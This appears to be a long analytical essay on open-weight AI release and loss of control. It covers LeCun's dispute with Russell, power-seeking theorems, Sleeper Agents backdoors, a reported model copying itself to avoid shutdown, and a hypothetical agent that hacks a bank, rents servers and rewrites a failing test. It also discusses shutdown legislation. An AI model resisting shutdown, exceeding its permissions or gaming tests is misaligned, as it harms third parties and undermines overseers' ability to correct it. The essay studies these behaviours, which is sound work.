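The forecasts may exaggerate the gap between the two sides. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance, which a single probability represents badly. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is 1/6 if you count only the side you are sure of, and 4/6 if you count every side that might have one. The forecasters may have differed in a similar way, with some counting only the risks they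 were sure of and others counting every risk they could not rule out. In one call, Blake agreed that existing safeguards did not seem sufficient and said that people might not invent better ones in time, yet gave catastrophe a tiny probability. Wesley, on the concerned side, could not see how those views fitted together.

### Polls about open release

No known survey has asked the same people about AI acting on its own and about open release, and compared their answers. The closest is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. Most respondents thought advanced AI models should be open source, a term the survey team deliberately left undefined.

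Respondents were also asked to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Deliberately harmful use came first, at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use at 9.9%. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% and existential risk for 3.4%. One respondent was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about how people would use much less intelligent systems.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues does not show that researchers favour openness because few of them fear losing control. Someone whose main worry is fraud may still think loss of control quite likely. O'Donovan and colleagues compared worries by sex, employer and several attitudes, but they do not report whether people who named alignment or existential risk were less keen on open models. They could still make that comparison because their data include both answers, although probably only a couple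 of hundred people named either worry.

Other polls cover release but not loss of control. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions one in which AI experts split over banning future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". That wording presents release as a question about misuse. OpenUK, which represents Britain's open-technology sector, announced that 75% of business professionals wanted large language models to be open (Angert, 2023, *Research*). It was promoting the technology it asked about, and its questions concerned transparency and competition.

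In a proper test, researchers would recruit people for their views on open weights rather than their views on extinction. They would describe a particular model and its abilities, and ask whether its developer should be free to publish the weights. Participants would separately estimate the risk from misuse and the risk that such a model would act against everyone's wishes and nobody could stop it. They would also need to say when they expected this loss of control, because some sceptics think the danger is centuries away.

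The decisive question would then be: "Suppose you learned that this model would never pursue aims of its own. Should its developer be free to publish the weights?" Imagine that, when asked earlier without this assumption, 80% of one group and 20% of the other said yes, a gap of 60 points. If the figures became 85% and 70%, the gap would shrink to 15 points, and fear of loss of control would account for most of the dispute. If they became 82% and 30%, the gap would still be 52 points, and most of the dispute would have to come from something else, such as concern about misuse or the concentration of power.

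The survey should also include the opposite case, in which people learn that the model probably would pursue its own aims and resist correction. Supporters of release who hold the tool view ought to change their minds, while those who agree with Zuckerberg might want the weights published even more.

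## The argument that intelligence brings no drive to dominate

Some supporters of open release are sure that AI will never turn against its owners. The best-known argument for this comes from Yann LeCun, who thinks that people who expect a takeover have confused intelligence with the wish to dominate. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when it began releasing its Llama models, and he now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

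The psychologist Steven Pinker had already made a similar complaint, objecting that such stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, in a passage that Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) reproduced. LeCun made his own version of the argument most fully in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and leave offspring, so people now assume that intelligence and dominance go together. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight without giving it the urge to, and argued that intelligence likewise helps achieve a goal without determining what the goal is.

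LeCun and Zador drew their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. LeCun gave a slightly different explanation in a 2023 social media post, saying that the drive evolves in species that live in hierarchies, such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves. On either account, the drive evolved for reasons that do not apply to software.

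LeCun also argues that intelligence and the wish to rule are unrelated even among people. He told TIME in 2024 that the smartest people do not run countries, and that he had no desire to be anyone's boss. In the 2023 post he pointed out that political and business leaders often employ people cleverer than themselves, most of whom do not want the top job. The TIME interviewer objected that people with an urge to dominate do end up in power. LeCun's examples show that a clever person can be content to serve, but they are weak evidence about machines, because a human aide's behaviour also depends on a salary, a conscience and a fear of prison, and it is unclear what would take their place in an AI.

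LeCun and Zador saw no reason for AI systems to have a survival instinct, since natural selection never shaped them, and thought their intelligence could serve whatever goals people chose. "We set their goals," LeCun told TIME, adding that nobody would buy an AI that wanted to dominate. He concludes that people will remain the "apex species", the one that sets the agenda, even after machines overtake them. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he expects scientists to direct AI systems as a professor directs research assistants, including those who are better at research than the professor.

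He accepts that bad design can produce a badly behaved AI but denies that such an AI could take over. He and Zador imagined a world war fought by superintelligent robots and thought even these robots would stay under human command.

### From obedient machines to open models

If machines do what their owners want, the main political question is who owns them. LeCun told TIME that AI assistants will soon supply most of the information people receive, and that the world cannot depend on a few companies on the American West Coast for it. He compared open models to Wikipedia, which works because people everywhere contribute to it. He gave a qualified yes when asked whether Meta should keep releasing its models as they approached human-level intelligence.

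LeCun saw two ways to deal with criminals and hostile states. Developers could keep the technology secret and hope it never reached them, or release it widely so that everyone else progressed fast enough to stay ahead. He preferred the second, which he described as "my good AI against your bad AI", with the good AIs acting as police. The interviewer objected that police forces work because they have a monopoly on force, which open models would take away. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere. The interviewer asked whether that was going well, and LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI.

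In June 2026 he made the case again in a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). By then he was promoting Project Tapestry, in which countries would train a shared model by exchanging parameters but not data. He compared limiting access to AI on security grounds to limiting the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". He responded to concerns about cyberattacks and recipes for biological weapons, but did not mention AI acting on its own.

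That speech still depends on his earlier argument, because the comparison with printing works only if an AI model resembles a book. A book may give a reader dangerous ideas, but it will not carry them out. His case for having many AI systems in a world of many languages and political traditions depends on the argument less. There would still be good reason for them even if some might develop aims of their own, though that danger would have to be weighed against the benefit. But "my good AI against your bad AI" fails if the good AI is not reliably on its owner's side. Zuckerberg's plan for agents to keep one another in check has the same weakness.

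LeCun also has a separate reason for calm. He thinks that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he told the UN audience that reaching that level would take much longer than two or three years. If he is right, releasing today's models could be safe even if he is wrong about obedience. But this reason would stop applying as the technology improved, while the argument about dominance is meant to hold at any level of intelligence. In his conversation with Manyika, he accepted that developers could raise the threshold for publishing research on safety or geopolitical grounds, though he warned that secrecy would slow them down.

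### Why a drive may be unnecessary

The people LeCun is arguing against mostly agree that intelligence does not determine goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, but his conclusion is the opposite of LeCun's. If intelligence can serve any goal, making a system more intelligent does nothing to make it care about people. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the thesis among the premises of the argument that advanced AI is dangerous.

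The danger then comes from the means an agent would choose, which is the subject of the instrumental convergence thesis. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for the thesis in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom lists five shared intermediate aims: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. To explain why an agent would keep its present goals, Tarsney uses Bostrom's example of an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If someone rewrites its goal so that it wants as few as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so by its present standards it should prevent the change.

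Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the point about survival this way: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In an older example, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that was set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard problem in mathematics, and turned the whole planet into computers to help.

None of these machines has a drive to dominate, which makes LeCun's comparison with animals less comforting than he suggests. Orangutans may have no such drive, but people did not need one either to clear much of the orangutans' forest for timber and palm oil.

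### The argument of September 2019

When LeCun shared the *Terminator* article online, Russell answered with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If the chance of being switched off is 1%, pressing the button raises the chance of coffee from 99% to 100%. If pressing it also carries no penalty, the best plan includes pressing it. Russell stressed that this requires no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, so it was irrelevant that nobody would build those in.

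Zador asked who had decided that this was the best plan. He argued that in the real world, a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots that people had built to protect them, and that an all-powerful robot could just put a force field round its off switch. Russell replied that his example was correct as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid. The example proves that an agent can have a reason to disable people without any drive to dominate, but it doesn't show how often real agents would have such a reason, because Russell left out the risk of retaliation.

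LeCun thought the scenario required designers clever enough to build a superintelligent machine but stupid enough to give it a foolish objective without safeguards. He compared omitting safeguards to building cars without brakes. He argued that designers would include safety terms in the objective and a way to add more when something unforeseen went wrong. They could also train part of the objective by showing the machine how to behave, much as parents teach children. If that failed, people could attack the machine physically or use a second machine built only to defeat it. He expected the second machine to win if it had similar computing power. He also argued that once the robot had delivered the coffee, it would have no further reason to resist being switched off.

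He also claimed that instrumental aims are much weaker than built-in ones, and cited the orangutan as proof. The orangutan suggests that an intelligent system without a drive to dominate is possible, but it doesn't show that engineers know how to build one.

Russell's best reply was that companies, including LeCun's employer, Facebook, already put bad objectives into powerful systems. He cited social media software that picks posts to get as many clicks as possible. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years before. Russell took this as an admission that clicks had been the wrong objective, while LeCun saw an ordinary case of engineers noticing a bad effect and fixing it.

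By the end they had narrowed the disagreement. LeCun thought they could agree that nobody can predict everything an objective will lead to, and that people must be able to update objectives when problems appear. They still disagreed about the chance that someone would accidentally build a system with a bad objective that was too powerful to ignore and somehow impossible to correct. Bengio worried that more capable systems would be better at exploiting flaws in their objectives and would do more damage when they did, leaving less time to react. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

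LeCun's Facebook example fits closed AI better than the open models he supports. Facebook controlled the only copy of its software in use, so it could correct the software for everyone. A developer cannot do that once it has released a model's weights. LeCun also argued that machines would be easier to control than people because we can change their objectives directly, but open weights also give that ability to anyone who wants to remove the safeguards.

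### A theorem about the off switch

Russell chose his robot's goal to make a point, so a sceptic could reasonably suspect that most goals give no reason to avoid shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically, and cited LeCun and Zador's article as an example of the sceptical view.

Suppose an agent has two choices. One turns it off for good, and the other takes it to a hallway where it can enter any of three rooms and stay there. Each of the four possible final states (off or in one of the rooms) gets a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, say evenly between 0 and 1. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one is a room three times in four. An agent that chooses perfectly and cares only about where it ends up will therefore avoid shutdown for three-quarters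 of possible rewards. With 99 rooms, it will avoid shutdown for 99% of them.

The theorem also applies to rewards that are not drawn at random. Suppose the rewards are 10, 3, 2 and 1. Of the 24 ways to assign them to the four states, 6 give the 10 to the off state and 18 give it to a room. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments where shutdown is a dead end, at least half of all such rearrangements favour avoiding it, whatever the starting rewards. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the figure to at least three-quarters for an environment with three alternatives to shutdown. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. The game ends if a ghost catches the player, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even if they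 are unrelated to the game's score.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s*, they calculate it as:

power of *s* = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can collect starting in *s*, with later rewards counting for less. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, which the agent cannot change. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. Power is the average of this amount over all the reward functions under consideration. If rewards fall evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward is there. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three draws.

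But more power is not always better. In another of their examples, one route lets the agent reach any of three final states, while a more direct route leads to only two of them. The first route gives the agent more power, but the direct route is the better choice two times in three.

The result also relies on strong assumptions. The agent chooses perfectly in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. It must care about the distant future. If only the next step matters, the agent compares the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the hallway, and each is higher half the time. The count also gives every rearrangement equal weight, although developers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, but only conjectured that such agents would gather resources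 at others' expense.

### Turner's second thoughts

Turner has since become one of the sharper critics of how people use the theorem. In May 2023 he added a note to his original blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the kind of simplified world the theorem describes.) He still considered the post's narrow technical claims correct, but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

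During training, a reward is a signal that changes a model's parameters. The theorem treats reward as what the finished model is trying to get. A trained model can pursue something else, as it did in the coin experiment, where a perfect reward-seeker would have followed the coin to its new place. In a note added to the paper, Turner and colleagues write that rewards sometimes describe a trained agent's goals fairly well, as in chess, and sometimes do not.

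Turner, the lead author of the best-known theorem about power-seeking AI, thinks his 2022 paper with Tadepalli has a better chance of applying to real systems. Without assuming a perfect agent, it analyzes decision-making processes that are retargetable, meaning that changing some setting can point them at different outcomes. Many such processes tend to keep options open, including some that settle for a good enough result, because more of the possible settings point to outcomes that require the agent to stay on. But Turner wrote on his website that even this paper makes the same mistake about rewards to a lesser degree. He added in September 2024 that he no longer felt so gloomy about technical alignment, and that most of the risk he still saw came from misuse.

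### The philosophers' objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for catastrophe conflates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI that merely found power useful might hold back for similar reasons.

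He also objects to counting outcomes. Suppose the engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three rooms, the best of the twelve outcomes will be in Dreamland three times in four. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would now choose Dreamland. Either the engineers have found a very easy solution to the shutdown problem, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

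Thorstad's other example is a man who could help an old lady across the road, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he is decent by luck, because his values came from his upbringing rather than a random draw. Thorstad thinks training shapes an AI's values in a similar way, though imperfectly. This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. The dispute is then about how well training works, which the theorem cannot settle.

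The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has a related objection. Tarsney and Thorstad report that he accepts that some aims are instrumentally convergent but does not think power is one of them. He finds that agents with randomly chosen desires may tend to keep their options open, but this tendency does not guarantee that they will. Removing humans from power might even reduce an agent's options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to deal with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds with an argument for an incentive to avoid shutdown that does not depend on how goals are distributed, but concedes that we cannot predict what agents will do from an incentive of unknown strength.

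Tarsney defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis. He studies agents that choose the option with the highest expected value, weighing each outcome by its probability, and confirms that power is useful to them for most goals. But often two options offer different kinds of power, such as money and allies, and we cannot say which an agent would choose without knowing its goals. The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an option that makes almost any outcome achievable is attractive whatever the agent wants. That would make the thesis a poor guide to most of today's agents and a better one to far more powerful successors. Someone who accepts this argument could therefore support releasing a present model and oppose releasing a later one, which was Mowshowitz's position on Llama in 2024.

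### How training could produce such aims

The arguments so far are about the means an agent would choose to achieve a goal it already has. Training could also directly give a language model a tendency to preserve itself or seek power, without the model reasoning that this would help it achieve a goal.

One source is the text the model learns from. Although natural selection did not shape the model, it shaped the people who wrote that text, who fear death, compete for status and resent being replaced. The text also includes the science fiction that LeCun and Zador blamed for the public's fears, in which computers such as HAL and Skynet fight back when people try to disconnect them. A model that has learned how such characters behave might imitate one in a similar situation. It would not need a lasting wish to survive to do this, and the imitation could do real damage if the model had access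 to tools.

The same text contains a lot of moral reasoning, which is why Thorstad is more hopeful. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible, and it refused, with sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a direct moral question is only a rough guide to what it will do in the middle of a long task; the accounting agent, for example, might also have said, if asked, that breaking into banks is wrong.

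Rewards are another source. Developers often train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. If an agent completes more tasks by acquiring extra permissions or working around obstacles, training will strengthen those habits, even if nobody intended it. Punishing the habits only partly solves the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that developers could end up rewarding an agent for seeking power discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely. It also cites an experiment with games in which the language models trained to maximise their score took the most power-seeking actions.

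LeCun still has a point about evolution. Animals that avoid death leave more offspring, whereas training rewards a model for finishing tasks, and staying switched on matters only when it helps the model finish them. Pressure towards self-preservation should therefore be weaker and less direct than it was for our ancestors. But his claim that we set machines' goals is too simple for trained models, because developers choose the text and the rewards and then have to find out what the model has learned from them.

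### What could test the argument

LeCun is right that intelligence alone does not create a wish to rule, and Bostrom agrees with him. LeCun's account of why people and wolves have that wish may also be right. But a machine without it could still resist control because doing so helps it complete an ordinary task, or because it learned to resist in training. Whether machines will stay subordinate now depends on whether safeguards work on trained systems, which has to be tested by experiment.

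Hinton has described an experiment in which an AI model, faced with replacement, copied itself to another server, and he concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". According to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), the researchers had told the model to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then showed it an email stating that the company had abandoned that goal and was therefore shutting the model down. The email also explained how the model could copy itself. A model that copies itself in that situation may have no survival instinct. It has found the obvious way to carry out its instructions, as Russell's robot did. Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it needs to survive, which is a prediction about instrumental reasoning and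 doesn't require an instinct.

A better test would give an agent an ordinary task, with no hint that the task matters more than anything else, and announce a shutdown at different points during and after it. LeCun predicted that the coffee robot would stop caring about survival once it had delivered the coffee. If agents resist only while the task is unfinished, they are treating survival as a means, but if they also resist afterwards, they have probably picked up something closer to a survival aim from their training. Researchers could then add a plain instruction to accept shutdown and see whether it works, as LeCun's comparison with brakes implies it should. For open-weight models, they would need to repeat the test after users had fine-tuned the model, because the developer's safeguards may be gone.

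## Whether the danger lies in the weights or in the systems built on them

A shutdown test always tests a model inside a particular system, with certain tools and instructions, and the same model might behave differently in another. Some supporters of open release conclude that nobody can sensibly call a model safe or dangerous in isolation. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used phishing as an example. An email that asks an employee to open an attachment before a deadline is ordinary. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so developers could only stop the model from writing phishing emails by stopping it from writing emails at all.

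They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters. If the defences belong there, they argued, it may not matter much for safety whether a model's weights are open or closed. They did see one notable advantage in closed models. The provider can look back through a user's requests and spot a pattern of abuse, which is much easier than building safety into the model.

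Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, thinks legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. In June 2024, in his newsletter *The Batch*, he compared AI models to electric motors, which people can put into blenders, dialysis machines or guided bombs. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful.

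The comparison works for the bomb, because somebody decided to build it. But a court can hold a motor maker responsible for a motor that catches fire in normal use, and the accounting agent's break-in looks more like that fire. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged a similar limit, writing that their essay was mainly about misuse and that its argument applied less strongly to accidents. One reason is that the argument depends on information the model lacks. The phisher keeps the attachment from the model, but nobody withheld anything from the accounting agent, which had received the bank's refusal of the login and had no instruction to break in.

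In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extended their argument to misalignment. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. People who fear superintelligence worry that greater capability will give AI systems enough power to put them beyond human control. Most of them doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to give those systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from gaining the power, using methods from ordinary engineering. A program should have access only to what its task requires (a principle called least privilege), fall back to a safe state when it malfunctions, and stop automatically when it crosses a preset limit.

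Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to reject badly behaved systems before trusting them with anything important. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them from a shop, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. A deceptive system might pass such trials by behaving well until it had enough power. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that AI can help solve.

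This is a reasonable account of how a hospital or an airline adopts new technology. It fits open weights less well, because one careless person can download a model and give it a bank password the same afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider a similar failure, in which an obscure user's agent escapes and copies itself. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help determine whether it is.

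They acknowledge that much depends on that judgement. They favour spreading open-source AI because they think it makes society more resilient, but they concede that it could unleash an uncontrollable superintelligence if the rival view of AI is right. So, on their view, beliefs about loss of control affect which release policy is best. But people who reject their view of AI can still think their policies may be right. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, takes this position on the grounds that defences need to keep up with adversaries' attacks.

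### What training leaves in the weights

Opponents of this view argue that the dangerous properties are in the model itself, so anyone who copies the weights copies them too. A scaffold can give an agent a browser and a command line, but the skill to find a flaw in a bank's server comes mostly from training. Habits such as working around obstacles or hiding failures also come mostly from training.

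The AI in the coin experiment, for example, kept its mistaken goal when researchers changed the game. In an interview that Prospect quoted, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, similarly described AI systems telling lies that neither their instructions nor their training was meant to produce.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This behavior survived standard safety training. Someone who downloaded such a model and tested it only with 2023 in the prompt would have found nothing wrong. But the researchers trained the behavior deliberately, so their experiment does not show how often ordinary training would produce something like it.

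The experiment also partly supports the other side, because the bad behaviour appeared only when the prompt contained the right year. The system around a model determines which inputs it gets, even though the weights determine how it responds to them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, recommends some safety measures in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. It rejects blanket statements in favour of either approach.

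### The parts of an agent

Dividing the system further makes it easier to see who can address a danger. An agent that runs on open weights has five parts.

| Part | Dangerous properties that depend on it | Who can change it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Skills such as hacking; habits such as hiding failures; readiness to refuse a request | Anyone, but only in their own copy; the developer can only offer a new version |
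| Scaffold | How long the agent works unsupervised, what it remembers, whether it can run code it has written | Whoever installs it; also the agent, if it can edit its own files |
| Permissions | What the agent can reach, such as email, money and servers | The operator and the owners of those accounts and servers; also the agent, if it can steal a password |
| Computing power | How fast the agent works, how many copies run, whether anyone can switch them off | The operator or the company that rents out the machines; also the agent, if it has money to rent more |
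| Operator | The task, how closely anyone checks the work, the decision to stop | The operator, under whatever pressure employers and the law apply |

The developer appears only in the first row and can do little even there. The developer of a closed model can usually stop an agent, even one running in someone else's scaffold, because the agent needs a response from the model for every step. If an open-weight agent copied itself to a rented server, only the server's owner could stop it, and the owner might not know what was running there.

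Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control roughly fit this division between weights and systems. The ability to undermine human control comes mostly from the weights, though a good scaffold and more computing power add to it. The tendency to use that ability comes from both the weights and the operator's instructions. The opportunity comes from the permissions an agent is given, at least until it is skilled enough to gain others without authorization.

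### One model in three systems

Suppose a model has learned to look for ways around obstacles without checking whether they are allowed. The owner of the small firm first uses it as a chatbot. She tells it that her bank's website has rejected her login, and it suggests exploiting a flaw in the bank's server. She rings the bank instead. A chatbot can still do serious harm through what it tells people, as the GPT-4o update showed, but it cannot break into anything unless someone acts on its advice.

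Next, a programmer runs the same weights as a coding agent in a closed environment, a sealed-off part of a computer with no internet connection. She asks it to repair the firm's accounting software until it passes a set of tests. One test keeps failing, so the agent rewrites the test. She may notice this when she reviews the changes. If she doesn't, the faulty software goes into use and causes trouble outside the closed environment, although the agent never left it. The seal also has to be strong enough for the model. A model that is very good at hacking might find a hole that a poor hacker never would, and that skill comes largely from the weights.

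Finally, the owner gives the agent internet access, her bank login, a company card and an account with a server rental firm. The login fails and the agent breaks into the bank, as before. When the bank blocks the office's connection, the agent uses the card to rent a server and continues from there. It has the same habit it had as a chatbot, but now it can act on it without anyone's help.

The owner could have prevented the first break-in attempt by keeping the agent off the internet, and the second by keeping the card. The developer could have prevented both by training the model to stop and ask when a login fails. There is little point in arguing over which missing precaution was the real cause. A decision about release depends more on which precautions the developer can still rely on after publishing the weights.

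### Hugging Face researchers against full autonomy

In February 2025, four researchers at Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that nobody should build the most independent agents (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They divided agents into five levels according to how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and how, and at the fourth, it also decides whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code, and they list the system, not a person, as being in control.

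Mitchell and colleagues think the top level of autonomy is different because developers of agents at the other four levels choose what code the agent can run. They can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause security breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that steps that look safe separately can be harmful in combination, and that an agent given access to a bank account for shopping could drain it. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify such risks. As a historical warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

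Mitchell and colleagues fear that AI agents could override human control, even though they doubt that these agents have genuine agency. Their doubt comes from the fact that AI agents are not known to have beliefs or intentions. Researchers at a company built around open models can therefore take loss of control seriously while attributing most of the danger to autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues trace inaccuracy and inconsistency to the underlying model, but argue that autonomy makes both worse.

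Their proposal is hard to apply to today's agents. Coding agents routinely write and run code, which puts them at the top level. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which a coding agent in a well-sealed environment does not do. The proposal is also hard to enforce for open weights, because an agent's level depends on its scaffold. The sample code for the top level is two short instructions, one to create code and one to execute it. A company that publishes weights cannot prevent somebody from adding those instructions, and people who cannot write them can use free agent software that already performs both steps.

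### California's rules on shutdown and modified copies

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, put the main responsibility on the model's developer. The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths from biological weapons and severe cyberattacks on infrastructure. It also covered cases in which a model acting with limited human oversight caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The accounting agent's break-in could have qualified if it had done that much harm.

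Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. Developers of open models objected to early drafts because they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. Legislators then limited the duty to training and to copies that the developer controlled, which made the rule possible to obey but left out the copies that would be hardest to stop. Fei-Fei Li, an AI scientist at Stanford, still warned in August 2024 that people would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete.

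The rules on modified copies were harder for open-weight developers to accept. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from causing a catastrophe or materially helping someone to cause one. This duty extended to copies combined with other software, which would include an agent's scaffold, and to most fine-tuned copies. Someone who fine-tuned a model took over the responsibility only after spending more than $10 million and using a great deal of computing power, but removing safeguards costs far less. Meta and other critics feared that developers would be held responsible for whatever strangers did with their models, and would stop releasing the best ones.

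Because "reasonable care" is less than a guarantee, a developer that had thoroughly tested fine-tuned copies might have had a good defence in court. But the critics were right that the bill made open release riskier for the developer than closed release, since only a closed provider could monitor users and correct its mistakes. In his veto message, Newsom sided with those who place the danger in the systems built on a model. He complained that the bill did not consider whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and that it imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks.

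### Liability for unintended actions

In November 2026 two Democrats and a Republican in Congress published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Jacobs complained in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), that AI companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies.

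The sponsors soon followed the outline with a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that became law, the bank might be able to claim compensation from the developer of the accounting agent's model, even though neither the developer nor the owner wanted a break-in. Government evaluators would also test models before companies deployed them, and the commerce secretary could block the release of an unacceptably dangerous one. Hashim and colleagues report that the secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost immediately, but that most other measures would take 18 months to start.

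Neither Jacobs's announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' account of the draft mentions open-weight models. If the final law makes no special provision for them, the government could test such a model and block its release, as it could for a closed one. After release, however, an emergency order could stop the developer's service but would not affect copies on other people's computers. The liability rule would also need to specify when a modified model stops being the original developer's. If the owner of the firm had accidentally weakened her agent's safeguards by training it on old invoices, she and the developer could each plausibly blame the other for the break-in.

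Other proposals deal with this more explicitly. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill, treats releasing an open-source system as deploying it, and counts anyone who substantially modifies an advanced system as one of its developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm even if nobody could prove a defect in the model. In its summary of the bill, the institute rules out the defence that a model "acted on its own" and says that open-weight releases carry responsibility.

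That bill would also make all the frontier developers in a chain jointly and severally liable, so a victim could claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose one frontier developer publishes a model, another modifies it, and the result causes $1 billion of damage. A court finds the second developer 70% responsible, but that company is bankrupt. The first then has to pay the whole $1 billion and cannot recover the second's $700 million share. This risk would be especially hard for a developer of open weights to manage, because it cannot monitor the modified copies or switch them off. A proponent of the agent view might answer that the developer gave up those powers voluntarily when it published the weights.

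### Deciding whether to release a model

If skills and habits come with the weights but do damage only in some systems, a developer should not rely on tests in a chat window or in its own carefully designed agent. A company that keeps its model closed can count some of its filters and monitoring as part of the system, because it will still control them after launch. Publishing the weights gives up control of the system, so a company that does this has to test the model in the riskiest systems users are likely to build, including after fine-tuning. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety depends on the system is therefore a weaker argument for open release than it first appears.

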